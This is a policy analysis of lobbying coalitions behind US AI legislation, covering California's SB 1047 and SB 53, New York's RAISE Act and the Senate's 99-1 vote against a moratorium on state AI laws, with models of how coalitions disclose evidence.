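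In Dodyk's example, a proposal starts with a 25 per cent chance of being good. A favourable study raises that to 60 per cent, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 10. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, two favourable studies give 87 per cent and one of each gives 33. The policymaker adopts any proposal with at least a 50 per cent chance of being good. When groups lobby separately, competition for approval pushes them to reveal what they find. As allies, they can back one proposal, pay for a second study if the first is unfavourable, and show only the favourable one. A policymaker who knows they might do this still puts the chance at 51 per cent, and adopts a proposal they might have rejected on the full evidence.

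If the policymaker demands 80 per cent instead, one favourable study is not enough, so the allies have to share both. The same coalition can therefore inform or mislead, depending on how easily the policymaker is satisfied. Dodyk offers no data on how often real coalitions hide findings, but the model suggests that legislators should ask a coalition's members separately about a bill's weak points.

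### The costs of breadth

Every new partner has to accept the common text. In Dodyk's model, a group whose ally wants nearly the same policy can propose exactly what it likes. The further apart their aims are, the more it has to concede, until no deal is worth making. Real allies can also settle on vague demands, which do little to help a legislator write the clauses.

Partners also risk their independence and reputation. Dwidar notes that advocacy groups depend on members and donors who may dislike the coalition's cause. A blocking coalition largely avoids both problems because it has no text to agree on. In one of Dwidar's examples, environmental justice groups and oil industry associations joined in 2018 to fight a change to the rules on petrol containing 15 per cent ethanol. Another example of a blocking coalition is the one behind the 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws.

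The political scientist William Riker's size principle, from *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), holds that when winners divide a fixed prize among themselves, they will form a coalition just large enough to win. If five people vote by majority on how to split $60, three can take $20 each. Admitting a fourth would cut each share to $15 and gain them nothing.

Lobbying coalitions have less reason to stay small. An audit law protects 40 supporters as well as it protects 20. Organisations have no votes in Congress, so nobody knows how many are enough, and Riker himself expected people to build larger coalitions when they were unsure of the numbers. Extra support is also useful because a bill has to get past two chambers and a president or governor, then withstand later attempts at repeal.

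Riker's principle does fit when each new ally wants its own clause. A bill loses votes if it carries too many demands, so an ally who asks for age checks on chatbots leaves less room for other demands. Allies who ask for nothing are almost always worth having. The difficulty of coordinating many similar groups is a likelier explanation for Lorenz's finding about size than Riker's principle, because the supporters Lorenz studied were not dividing a prize.

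### Do varied supporters carry a bill, or join a good one?

Some bills that attract diverse support would have succeeded without it. Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz placed 1,007 congressional bills on a political scale and found that moderate proposals advanced more often than partisan ones. Moderate bills are also easier for diverse groups to endorse. With the FRONTIER Act, the effect of broad support is hard to separate from the effect of moderation, because the narrower preemption clause that won over Public Knowledge probably also made the bill more acceptable to some legislators.

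Lorenz accounted for the sponsor's party, the number of groups lobbying and how evenly they were divided, but warns that some other factor could still drive both diversity and success. Phinney found that diverse coalitions form when an issue is prominent, uncertain and closely fought. If advocates work hardest to recruit unlike allies for difficult bills, a simple comparison will instead understate how much those allies help. Even research on how groups choose partners has been mostly correlational, so Junk and Aizenberg used a survey experiment in *Teaming up with strangers*.

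### How far the findings apply to AI bills

No study published by December 2026 appears to have tested whether diverse coalitions win more often on AI legislation. Advocates therefore have to rely on evidence from other subjects, much of it more than ten years old, and some of it applies to AI better than the rest.

Junk's result suggests that a broad coalition can help in prominent fights such as the one over preemption, where many groups are lobbying. It also suggests that a broad coalition may only slow down the technical clauses of an audit bill, which few groups follow. If Congress leaves those details to the Commerce Department, though, Dwidar's findings on agencies are a better guide, and they suggest that a mixed group of organisations has the advantage.

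Lorenz's findings on divided government should also become more relevant in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress while Donald Trump remains president. Committee chairs will then have more reason to look for bills that both parties can accept. But in the House, the hardest step for AI bills has been getting from committee to the floor. Varied support might help there too, though party leaders may care more about the president's wishes.

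### What keeps a coalition together

Even a coalition with the right members can break up before the vote. Levi and Murphy (2006) studied the alliances behind the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle and distinguished event coalitions, which form for one occasion, from enduring ones. An event coalition needs little more than a common aim and a date, but partners who expect to cooperate for years need to trust each other's promises and have rules for making decisions and sharing costs. Dwidar cites Levi and Murphy as part of the evidence that coalitions are most likely to break up when partners clash over ideology, priorities or lobbying style.

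Shared beliefs, which the advocacy coalition framework emphasises, are only part of what makes coalitions succeed. ORS Impact (2025), in a review of research for a foundation interested in criminal justice reform, lists ten conditions for success. They include shared goals and diverse membership, but also money, staff, governance and power sharing.

Many alliances fall between Levi and Murphy's two types. The Coalition Against Religious Discrimination, another of Dwidar's examples, has come together about a dozen times since the late 1990s with a changing list of members. AI safety coalitions look similar so far, with signatories that partly overlap from one joint letter to the next.

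Members also have to keep contributing. Heaney and Leifeld suggest in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may contribute more to a coalition with members from both parties if they take this as a sign that it will succeed. A conservative ally could then help by encouraging other members to work harder, even if it changes no official's mind. If the Institute for Family Studies abandoned the demands in the September letter, some of the other signatories might decide to spend less time on the campaign.

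## How did supporters and opponents shape the frontier AI bills of California and New York?

Opponents and wavering companies changed the frontier AI bills of California and New York much more than most supporters did. Actors, unions, parents and women's groups gave the bills publicity and votes but seldom asked for clauses of their own. AI companies, trade associations and two governors asked for changes and got much of what they wanted.

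### Who backed SB 1047, and when

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. By June 2024 the bill covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, at a cost of over $100 million. No model that large existed yet. Developers would have had to check whether such a model could help cause mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable.

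The bill had three sponsoring organisations with different aims. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund worked on catastrophic risk. Encode Justice, now Encode AI, was a youth movement founded by teenagers. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, wanted the benefits of AI to reach more people. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author favoured the bill and relied on anonymous supporters, this third group had the idea for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who could not afford to train large models. The blog says "some kind of deal" put the group's wishes and the safety advocates' into one bill.

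Economic Security California Action also defended a clause requiring cloud companies and frontier developers to publish uniform prices. In the April analysis by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), the group argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to computing power and large models, and could favour some customers over others.

That April analysis lists 41 supporters, mostly AI safety groups and technology startups, with one union, the Iron Workers. By June, the Latino Community Foundation and the California branch of the service workers' union SEIU had also registered support, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). The most famous supporters joined too late to change the text and do not seem to have tried. Elon Musk endorsed the bill in late August, after its last major amendments, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA wrote to Governor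 Gavin Newsom in September, when he could only sign or veto it.

SAG-AFTRA brought fame to the campaign for SB 1047 and asked its roughly 160,000 members to speak up for the bill. Its letter, which The Verge published with *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024), warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons but based its appeal on what members had already suffered, including fake pornography and stolen likenesses. Two other bills contained the union's more direct demand, control over digital copies of performers, and Newsom signed both in September while he was still considering SB 1047. A group of celebrities then thanked him for the two laws and asked him to sign the third, and the union's leaders were still giving interviews for the campaign on the day of the veto, which suggests that they cared about more than likenesses.

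Dean Ball, a critic of the bill whom Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, wrote that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members, some of whom dismissed catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. He may be right about their motives, but they stayed in the coalition after getting what they most wanted.

Musk's support was useful for a different reason. Opponents described SB 1047 as an attack on progress by nanny-state Democrats, and nobody could plausibly call Musk one. The law would probably also have covered his own company, xAI. But he had endorsed Donald Trump for president in July, so a Democratic governor could hardly cite his support to defend signing the bill.

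Encode Justice supplied young campaigners, and more than 100 youth leaders backed SB 1047. The National Organization for Women and Fund Her, which helps to elect progressive women, compared AI to social media, which they thought had been regulated too late. ParentsTogether Action (2024) made a similar argument to Newsom, appealing to him as a father. The president of the National Organization for Women told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a broader effort to hold large technology companies accountable. None of these groups appears to have made its support conditional on a clause about deepfakes, children or jobs, so the bill remained focused on catastrophic risk even as its supporters became much more varied.

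### What the amendments gave away

The Assembly privacy committee made the first big changes, in June, and several of them strengthened the bill. It made outside audits compulsory from 2028 and turned a vague duty to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models into a prohibition. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that one exemption was impossible to use, because developers had to show that a model was harmless before training it. The committee agreed that the exemption made little sense and deleted it, which left every covered developer with safety duties. The committee conceded more to opponents on the duty to shut models down. Open-source developers, who let anyone download and alter their models, feared having to build a kill switch into them, so the committee limited the duty to copies that a developer controlled.

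On July 23 Anthropic (2024) sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a letter headed "support if amended". The company wanted the state to make developers publish safety plans without dictating their contents. It also wanted a developer to share liability for a catastrophe if a bad plan had contributed to it. Anthropic promised to support the bill if all its changes were made, but warned that it might not if only some were. The committee passed an amended version on August 15.

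| What Anthropic asked for | What the August text did |
|---|---|
| No penalties before harm, except for missing or false safety plans and imminent danger | Allowed fines only after harm or an imminent threat, but let the attorney general seek court orders earlier |
| No Frontier Model Division, the proposed state regulator | Dropped the division and gave three of its duties to an existing agency |
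| The quality of a safety plan as a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Agreed |
| No uniform pricing rules | Agreed |
| No references to perjury | Agreed |
| Responsibility for a modified model only if the changes cost at least $10 million or 10 per cent of the original, whichever was greater | Set a fixed threshold of $10 million |
| No customer checks by cloud companies | Kept the checks |
| Fifteen days to report an incident, instead of 72 hours | Kept 72 hours |
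| Narrower whistleblower protection | Eased the rules for contractors only |

The Verge reported that the amendments responded directly to Anthropic's complaints, and the $10 million figure is good evidence for that. The clause on reasonable care is weaker evidence, since the June text already had model jury instructions that weighed the quality of a developer's safety plan. Others had asked for some of the same changes. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Nathan Calvin credits startups as well as larger companies with the removal of the pricing rules. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* suggests that false descriptions of the bill also affected its final amendment.

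Economic Security California Action, a sponsor, lost one of its own clauses when the pricing rules were removed, but uniform pricing was evidently not its core demand. The group kept CalCompute, which the amendments moved to the University of California, and continued campaigning. Its director, Teri Olle, blamed the veto on the power of the technology industry and mentioned neither prices nor CalCompute.

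The concessions won little support. On August 21 Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this and listed the requests that legislators had refused. It also blamed the bill's proponents for recognising too late how much opposition the bill's burdens would cause. OpenAI announced its opposition to the bill the same day. The Senate had first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, before the lobbying peaked. After the amendments, the Assembly passed it by 49 to 15, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a release from Wiener's office. The Senate then passed it again, but by only 29 to 9.

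### The case against SB 1047

Between April and June, the number of registered opponents grew from 9 to 19, with two more groups opposed unless the bill changed. Most opponents were trade associations, including some with little connection to AI, such as the California Land Title Association. Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote their own letters, while the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator led a much louder campaign. An *Open Letter* asking for a veto had more than 100 signatories, including founders, investors and academics.

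Many opponents worried about liability. The Chamber of Commerce argued that a developer should not be liable for harm that a user intended and the developer could not foresee. The problem was hardest for open-source developers, who cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. The August text partly addressed these concerns by holding developers responsible only if their model had materially enabled the harm. Anthropic also countered that a developer, unlike a laptop maker, can train its product to refuse dangerous requests. But someone can remove that training from an open model, so the rule probably would have discouraged some open releases.

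The Chamber also objected that the bill regulated the technology instead of its risky uses. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, told Fortune (2024) that sensible proposals existed but SB 1047 was not one. Critics in the same article warned that it would hurt startups, help a few rich companies and let China take the lead. The Assembly privacy committee replied that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, a sum that few startups could spend. Three of the largest companies also opposed the bill, which suggests that it would not have protected them, although companies may dislike a law even if it would hurt their rivals more.

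Fortune (2024) reported in August that OpenAI wanted Congress to act instead of California and claimed that companies would leave the state. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called threats to leave "just theater". Wiener pointed out that moving would not exempt companies from the bill because it covered any developer doing business in California.

Several Democrats in Congress sided with the companies. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", and Ro Khanna, a progressive from Silicon Valley, also opposed it. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly on August 19 that the amendments had improved the bill but that its basic design still had substantial problems. Eight groups, including free-market think tanks, a startup lobby and the Bay Area Council, cited these objections in a joint letter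 on the R Street Institute's page *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. Opposition from members of his own party made a veto considerably safer for Newsom.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that a state law might well be justified. He mainly objected that the bill chose models by their size and cost. He wrote that small, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill would hold large systems to strict standards even for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and where people use them.

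Astral Codex Ten found the governor's objections hard to believe and doubted that anyone really thought the bill should have covered smaller models. This skepticism goes too far, because the argument about how models are used came almost directly from the Chamber of Commerce. Wiener complained that the governor's office had not raised its concerns while legislators could still amend the bill.

Newsom's later conduct is a better reason to doubt him. The law he signed a year later kept the 10^26 threshold he had criticised and placed its main duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. It changed the burden on large models but did not cover small ones. Supporters suspected that donors had persuaded him, in particular the investor Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a recall vote in 2021. They had no direct evidence that this decided the matter.

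SB 1047's supporters gave Newsom a respectable reason to sign it. The sponsors' release on the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), lists five unions, more than 180 artists, over 120 employees of frontier AI companies and 4,000 people who had called his office. It also claims that 77 per cent of California voters supported the bill. A poll whose wording both sides helped write found a smaller majority, with 62 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against. But few of those voters were likely to punish Newsom for a veto, and he could point to more than a dozen narrower AI bills he had signed that month.

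### SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced an expert group on frontier models. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had written against SB 1047. In its June 2025 report, the group recommended that developers disclose how they manage risk, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it did not endorse any bill.

Wiener had already introduced SB 53, and the Senate passed it 37–0 in May. The Assembly later added the bill's main safety rules, which were duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025), so the unanimous vote is little evidence of support for them. The Secure AI Project, which had replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor, defended the bill by matching each clause to the expert group's recommendations. This was shrewd because Newsom would have found it awkward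 to reject a bill built on advice he had requested.

Economic Security California Action and Encode stayed on as sponsors for SB 53. The final list of 48 supporters includes SEIU California, the Iron Workers and the state's labor federation, all of which had backed SB 1047. It also includes Common Sense Media, a large child-safety group, the California Democratic Party and the University of California. SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and xAI are missing, though they may just have had less interest in a narrower bill. The list is also incomplete, since it omits Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53 the day before officials last checked the list.

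Child-safety and youth groups were more prominent this time. Encode AI's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025), sent while Newsom was considering the bill, has more than 20 signatories, including Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Parents Television and Media Council. They too pointed to the years when social media went unregulated. But SB 53 has no rules on how chatbots should treat children. California addressed that in separate bills.

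The opposition shrank to eight registered groups. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association not among them, also objected in writing. It called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and feared that published safety reports would reveal business secrets or weaknesses that attackers could exploit. It also argued, much as Newsom had in 2024, that a threshold based on computing costs could catch harmless models and miss small dangerous ones. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

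### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53. Two Democrats, Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, wrote the bill. It required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of 10 and 30 per cent of a model's development costs, excluding labour, which gives the same amounts for a $100 million model.

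Unlike Newsom, Governor Kathy Hochul could bargain over a bill's text after the legislature had passed it. A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will soon pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments. Technology trade groups and investors opposed the original RAISE Act. By December Hochul had SB 53 as a model for a milder law, and she proposed replacing most of the RAISE Act with California's wording.

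The agreement she reached with legislators that month removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. It adopted California's revenue threshold of $500 million and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Bores and Gounardes kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much stricter than California's, and the deal created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The California wording suggests that Hochul was the immediate source of most of the changes. Industry pressure was probably behind them, but they can't clearly be attributed to any one company or association.

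More than 150 parents had asked Hochul to sign the bill without changes. They failed, but the coalition did not visibly break up. Bores and Gounardes welcomed the deal, and OpenAI and Anthropic praised the law while calling for federal rules. Supporters had little reason to hold out for the original bill, since Hochul could have vetoed it and President Trump had just signed an executive order against state AI laws. They did not treat the result as final, however. Bores, by then the target of an industry-funded super PAC in his run for Congress, and Encode AI signed the September 2026 letter asking the Senate for compulsory audits.

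### The three texts compared

The table shows SB 1047 as California's legislature passed it and the RAISE Act as New York amended it. The last column covers the changes between SB 1047 and SB 53.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Likely source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Developers could share liability for a catastrophe if they failed to take reasonable care | No new liability for catastrophes | No new liability for catastrophes | Industry objections; Anthropic had wanted to keep a form of liability |
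| Duties before release | Test the model, add safeguards, and withhold it if the risk is unreasonable; outside audits | Publish a report on the model and its risk assessments | Publish similar information | Newsom and his expert group |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | None | None | Industry and open-source developers |
| Safety framework | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | The company chooses the contents but must follow them | Similar to SB 53 | Anthropic proposed this in 2024, and the expert group recommended disclosure in 2025 |
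| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Within 72 hours | Anthropic asked for 15 days in 2024 |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and some contractors' staff | Protects employees who report serious risks or violations | No new protection | Anthropic wanted narrower rules; the expert group favoured broad ones |
| Public computing | Creates CalCompute | Plans CalCompute, if the state provides money | None | The idea came from Economic Security California Action; no clear source for the cut |
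| Penalties | Up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, then 30 per cent | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Industry had called the penalties harsh; no single group stands out |

SB 53 is fairly close to the first half of what Anthropic proposed in July 2024. It requires companies to publish a safety plan and lets the state fine them for lying about it or failing to follow it. The law leaves out the second half, which would have made companies liable for a catastrophe that a poor plan helped to cause. Anthropic had called this liability the core of its proposal, and without it a company can publish a weak plan and still comply with the law. In August 2024, Anthropic warned that public disapproval alone would be a very soft incentive.

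Legislators also weakened SB 53 late in its passage. An earlier version let California's attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. In the final version, the Department of Technology can only advise legislators on changing the law's scope, according to the Assembly floor analysis (California Legislature, 2025). Neither the Assembly nor the Senate floor analysis names a group that asked for this change. In a letter reproduced in both, the Secure AI Project still praises the power that the amendment removed.

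## Why did the Senate vote 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws?

In June 2025, while New York's legislature was passing the RAISE Act, the US Senate was debating a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws that could have stopped New York from enforcing the act. The moratorium had a real chance of passing until the last evening, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. By then its backers knew they would lose and voted with its opponents, so the real division was much closer than the count.

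### A ban becomes a condition on broadband money

Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces the idea of a ban to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024. When the Trump administration invited comments on its AI plan early in 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz asked for relief from state laws. The trade group TechNet, whose members include Anthropic, suggested a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models, to last until national standards existed. House Republicans went much further, proposing to block nearly all state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place.

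The House passed the budget bill in May by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in it.

Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, which requires every provision to affect the budget. A plain ban on state laws would probably have failed that test. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of receiving federal money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which extends internet service to underserved areas. CFO Dive reported that the Senate parliamentarian, who rules on such questions, accepted this version on June 21. The ruling astonished lobbyists who opposed the ban. The parliamentarian reopened the matter a few days later, and another revision limited how much money a state could lose.

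| Version | Length | What a state that regulated AI would lose | Laws it could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, May | Ten years | The power to enforce its AI laws | A few exceptions |
| Senate, early June | Ten years | Broadband money, with a dispute over whether this meant $500 million or the whole $42 billion programme | "Generally applicable" laws |
| Senate, late June | Ten years | A share of a new $500 million fund; a state that took this money and then broke the terms also risked its share of the larger programme | The same |
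| Blackburn–Cruz, June 29 | Five years | The same | The same, including laws on child safety and on a person's name, voice and likeness, but only if they passed a new test |

The condition would have put the most pressure on rural states, many of them Republican. Montana and New York expected similar sums from the broadband programme, but Obsolete calculated that the money equalled 22 per cent of Montana's state budget and 0.3 per cent of New York's.

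### Who fought the moratorium

State officials stood to lose laws they had just passed. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the moratorium would undo new protections for children, and that the Texas legislature could not meet again to replace them for two years. Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers wrote to Congress to oppose the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. The governors were careful to praise the rest of Trump's bill, which let Republican senators oppose the moratorium without appearing to oppose the president.

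Child-safety groups brought bereaved parents into the opposition to the ban, including Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. Musicians wanted to save Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy a performer's voice without consent. The dockworkers' union wanted states to still be able to protect workers from automation, and consumer groups worried about fraud, rents and insurance. Among conservatives, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Steve Bannon, a former Trump aide with a popular podcast, objected to special treatment for large technology companies. Other conservatives cared more about states' rights.

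AI safety groups did a good deal of the lobbying. The Future of Life Institute's chief lobbyist, Jason Van Beek, had worked on Senate Majority Leader John Thune's 2004 campaign and then spent two decades as a Senate aide. The Texas Tribune reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation was lobbying Congress, and that the Alliance for Secure AI was preparing advertisements to remind conservative viewers that Cruz himself had voiced alarm about AI "going rogue".

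Mostly, though, these groups used their partners' arguments. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, Encode AI talks about deepfake pornography and scams against the elderly. None of the twenty objections in the committee's two lists mentions AI-designed weapons or a loss of human control. The closest is from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who thought AI might change the world within two years and called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument". Whoever compiled the lists presumably chose objections that would persuade senators, so the lists aren't a neutral sample, but they do suggest which arguments people in the Senate thought would work.

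### The case for the moratorium

Supporters of the ban argued first that complying with many different state laws would be expensive. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and almost 1,000 more proposed. A company that sells software nationally would have to check whether each law applied, and check again whenever legislators amended it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz at a hearing that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. Large companies can hire lawyers in every state. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, said a national standard would benefit smaller firms, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax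 Bill to Override State Laws* (2025).

Supporters of the ban also argued that AI is interstate commerce, which Congress should govern. Companies rarely build a separate model for each state, so a strict law in California can determine what people in Texas can use. Some conservatives particularly disliked the idea of Democratic states imposing their values this way. Others feared that state rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up.

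Supporters of the moratorium also rejected the claim that it would leave people unprotected. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* lists general laws that states could still enforce, including civil rights law, product recalls, rules against deceptive business practices and the common law under which people sue for negligence. On this view, civil rights law already applies to a lender who discriminates with an algorithm, and a pause on AI-specific laws would give Congress time to decide what else was necessary.

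The argument about cost is the best of these. Obsolete asked supporters of the ban for examples of state laws with contradictory requirements, and Chilson could offer only differing definitions. But rules can be expensive to follow even when they don't contradict one another, especially for a firm with no legal department.

The Senate's version would still have left companies with a patchwork of state laws, because states could refuse the money. California and New York, whose bills worried the industry most, could easily afford to refuse it, and the states that accepted the ban would mostly have been poorer ones. The supporters' arguments make a better case for a binding national standard, which the bill did not contain. Representative Jay Obernolte, who later wrote the FRONTIER Act, had said in February 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing", but he backed the moratorium in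 the House.

### The compromise and its loophole

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the moratorium's most prominent opponent in her party. On June 18 she joined Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and the attorneys general of both their states for an online discussion of the moratorium's dangers. Cruz needed to win her back, and on Sunday, June 29, they announced a deal. It halved the moratorium to five years and named the kinds of law Blackburn most wanted to protect, which covered children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the right to control one's own name, voice and likeness.

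*The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), a legal analysis published that evening, noted that the new text listed the protected subjects as examples of "generally applicable" laws, which the moratorium already spared. The text then required that such laws not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A comma before this condition suggested that it applied to everything in the list.

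An old law that forbids advertisers to use a singer's face without permission would probably have survived the ban, because it applies to photographers and AI companies alike. The ELVIS Act would probably have failed, because legislators wrote it to deal with AI and nearly all the cost of complying falls on AI companies. A law that imposed a reasonable burden could still fail if the burden was disproportionate. Another phrase in the text, about what a law needed to achieve its purpose, might have led some courts to be lenient. But Arnold and Bullock thought that companies could probably sue to block enforcement, so states would have had to defend their laws one at a time.

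More than 130 organisations argued in a June 30 letter to senators that laws on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithms burden AI "by design", because AI causes the problems those laws address. The more specifically a state law targeted a danger from AI, the less likely it was to survive. A carve-out that depended on how much a law burdened AI therefore offered child-safety groups and musicians almost nothing in return for dropping their opposition. The organisations also warned that temporary federal bans tend to become permanent, so shortening the ban was not much of a concession either.

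The signatories formed a typical blocking coalition. Common Sense Media, Encode AI, the Young People's Alliance and Americans for Responsible Innovation headed the list, which also included the NAACP, Greenpeace USA, the teachers' union AFT, the Music Artists Coalition and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

R Street read the clause differently, arguing that the deal merely spelled out what the moratorium already exempted, and that states were more likely to abuse the exemption by presenting AI rules as general ones. That could also have happened, since both sides can litigate vague wording. But this would not have reassured a parents' group, which would have had to wait for the courts to decide whether its law could still be enforced.

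The way Cruz and Blackburn negotiated made things worse. Common Sense Media complained that they had written the language without its input, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's release *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. The AFL-CIO said in the same release that the new version was worse than the old one because the burden test would also weaken the common law. Bannon and others angrily contacted Blackburn's office, according to Woolf.

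Blackburn withdrew on Monday, saying in a statement published by Axios (2025) that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". That night she and Cantwell introduced an amendment to remove the moratorium.

### How close the vote really was

Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats 47. If every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, they would need four Republicans for a majority. Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had objected to it, and at least two others had expressed doubts.

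If Blackburn had kept to her deal and the doubters had stayed loyal, the amendment would have had 50 votes, one too few. Even Johnson may have been open to persuasion, since he had told Bloomberg that a ten-year freeze "might be a little long" and the deal had cut it to five. Cruz later said that the compromise would have "passed easily", according to *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025). That might be expected from the losing sponsor, but Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media and an opponent of the moratorium, also said that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived".

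After Blackburn dropped her support, Cruz withdrew the compromise. Mark Beall, a lobbyist for the AI Policy Network, recalled that at about one in the morning "everyone sort of realised that the votes weren't there". Cruz spoke at 4:04 a.m., and the vote opened five minutes later (Senate Daily Press Gallery, 2025). Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the whole budget bill, voted to keep it.

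Once the moratorium was certain to lose, senators who had favoured it had little reason to defend it, particularly when opponents would call a vote for it a vote against children. The 99 votes are therefore poor evidence of what senators thought about state AI laws, and even weaker evidence of support for rules on catastrophic risk. The count before Blackburn's withdrawal, when the Senate was split roughly in half, is a better guide.

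Blackburn was open to preemption. She said in her statement that states must be free to act "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" such as her own Kids Online Safety Act. In December 2025 her spokesperson told Fox News that she still wanted a federal framework, provided it protected "children, consumers, creators, and conservatives". AI safety advocates could count on her to vote against a moratorium without federal protections, but she might support a federal law that protected those groups and overrode state rules on frontier models.

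Still, without the governors, parents and musicians in the coalition, Blackburn might have had no reason to leave the deal. Republican leaders also had to consider the House, where the budget bill had passed by one vote and Greene was threatening to oppose it if it returned with the moratorium still in it.

The moratorium fight may also have helped AI safety groups in New York. A consultant to the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that supporters of the RAISE Act had feared that the state's two Democratic senators, Chuck Schumer and Kirsten Gillibrand, would press Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. Nancy Pelosi had similarly opposed SB 1047 in California. Schumer and Gillibrand stayed silent, and the consultant thought the moratorium had made it awkward for national Democrats to oppose any AI regulation. This is one anonymous person's interpretation, though it fits the contrast with California.

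### The defence bill

In November 2025 Trump urged Congress to try again and suggested using the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, led the effort with Republican leaders' support. Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) lists Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz among the companies that wanted a federal standard to override state laws. Some drafts now included narrow federal rules, which partly answered the complaint that the earlier moratorium had replaced state laws with nothing.

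Much of the summer's coalition returned to oppose preemption in the defence bill. More than 290 state lawmakers signed a letter to Congress, and faith leaders, whistleblowers and unions sent separate letters, according to MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*. Several Republican governors also objected again. Thune said that senators were looking for a version that preserved states' rights but that "both sides are kind of dug in". On December 2 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, announced that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption and that Republicans would look for another.

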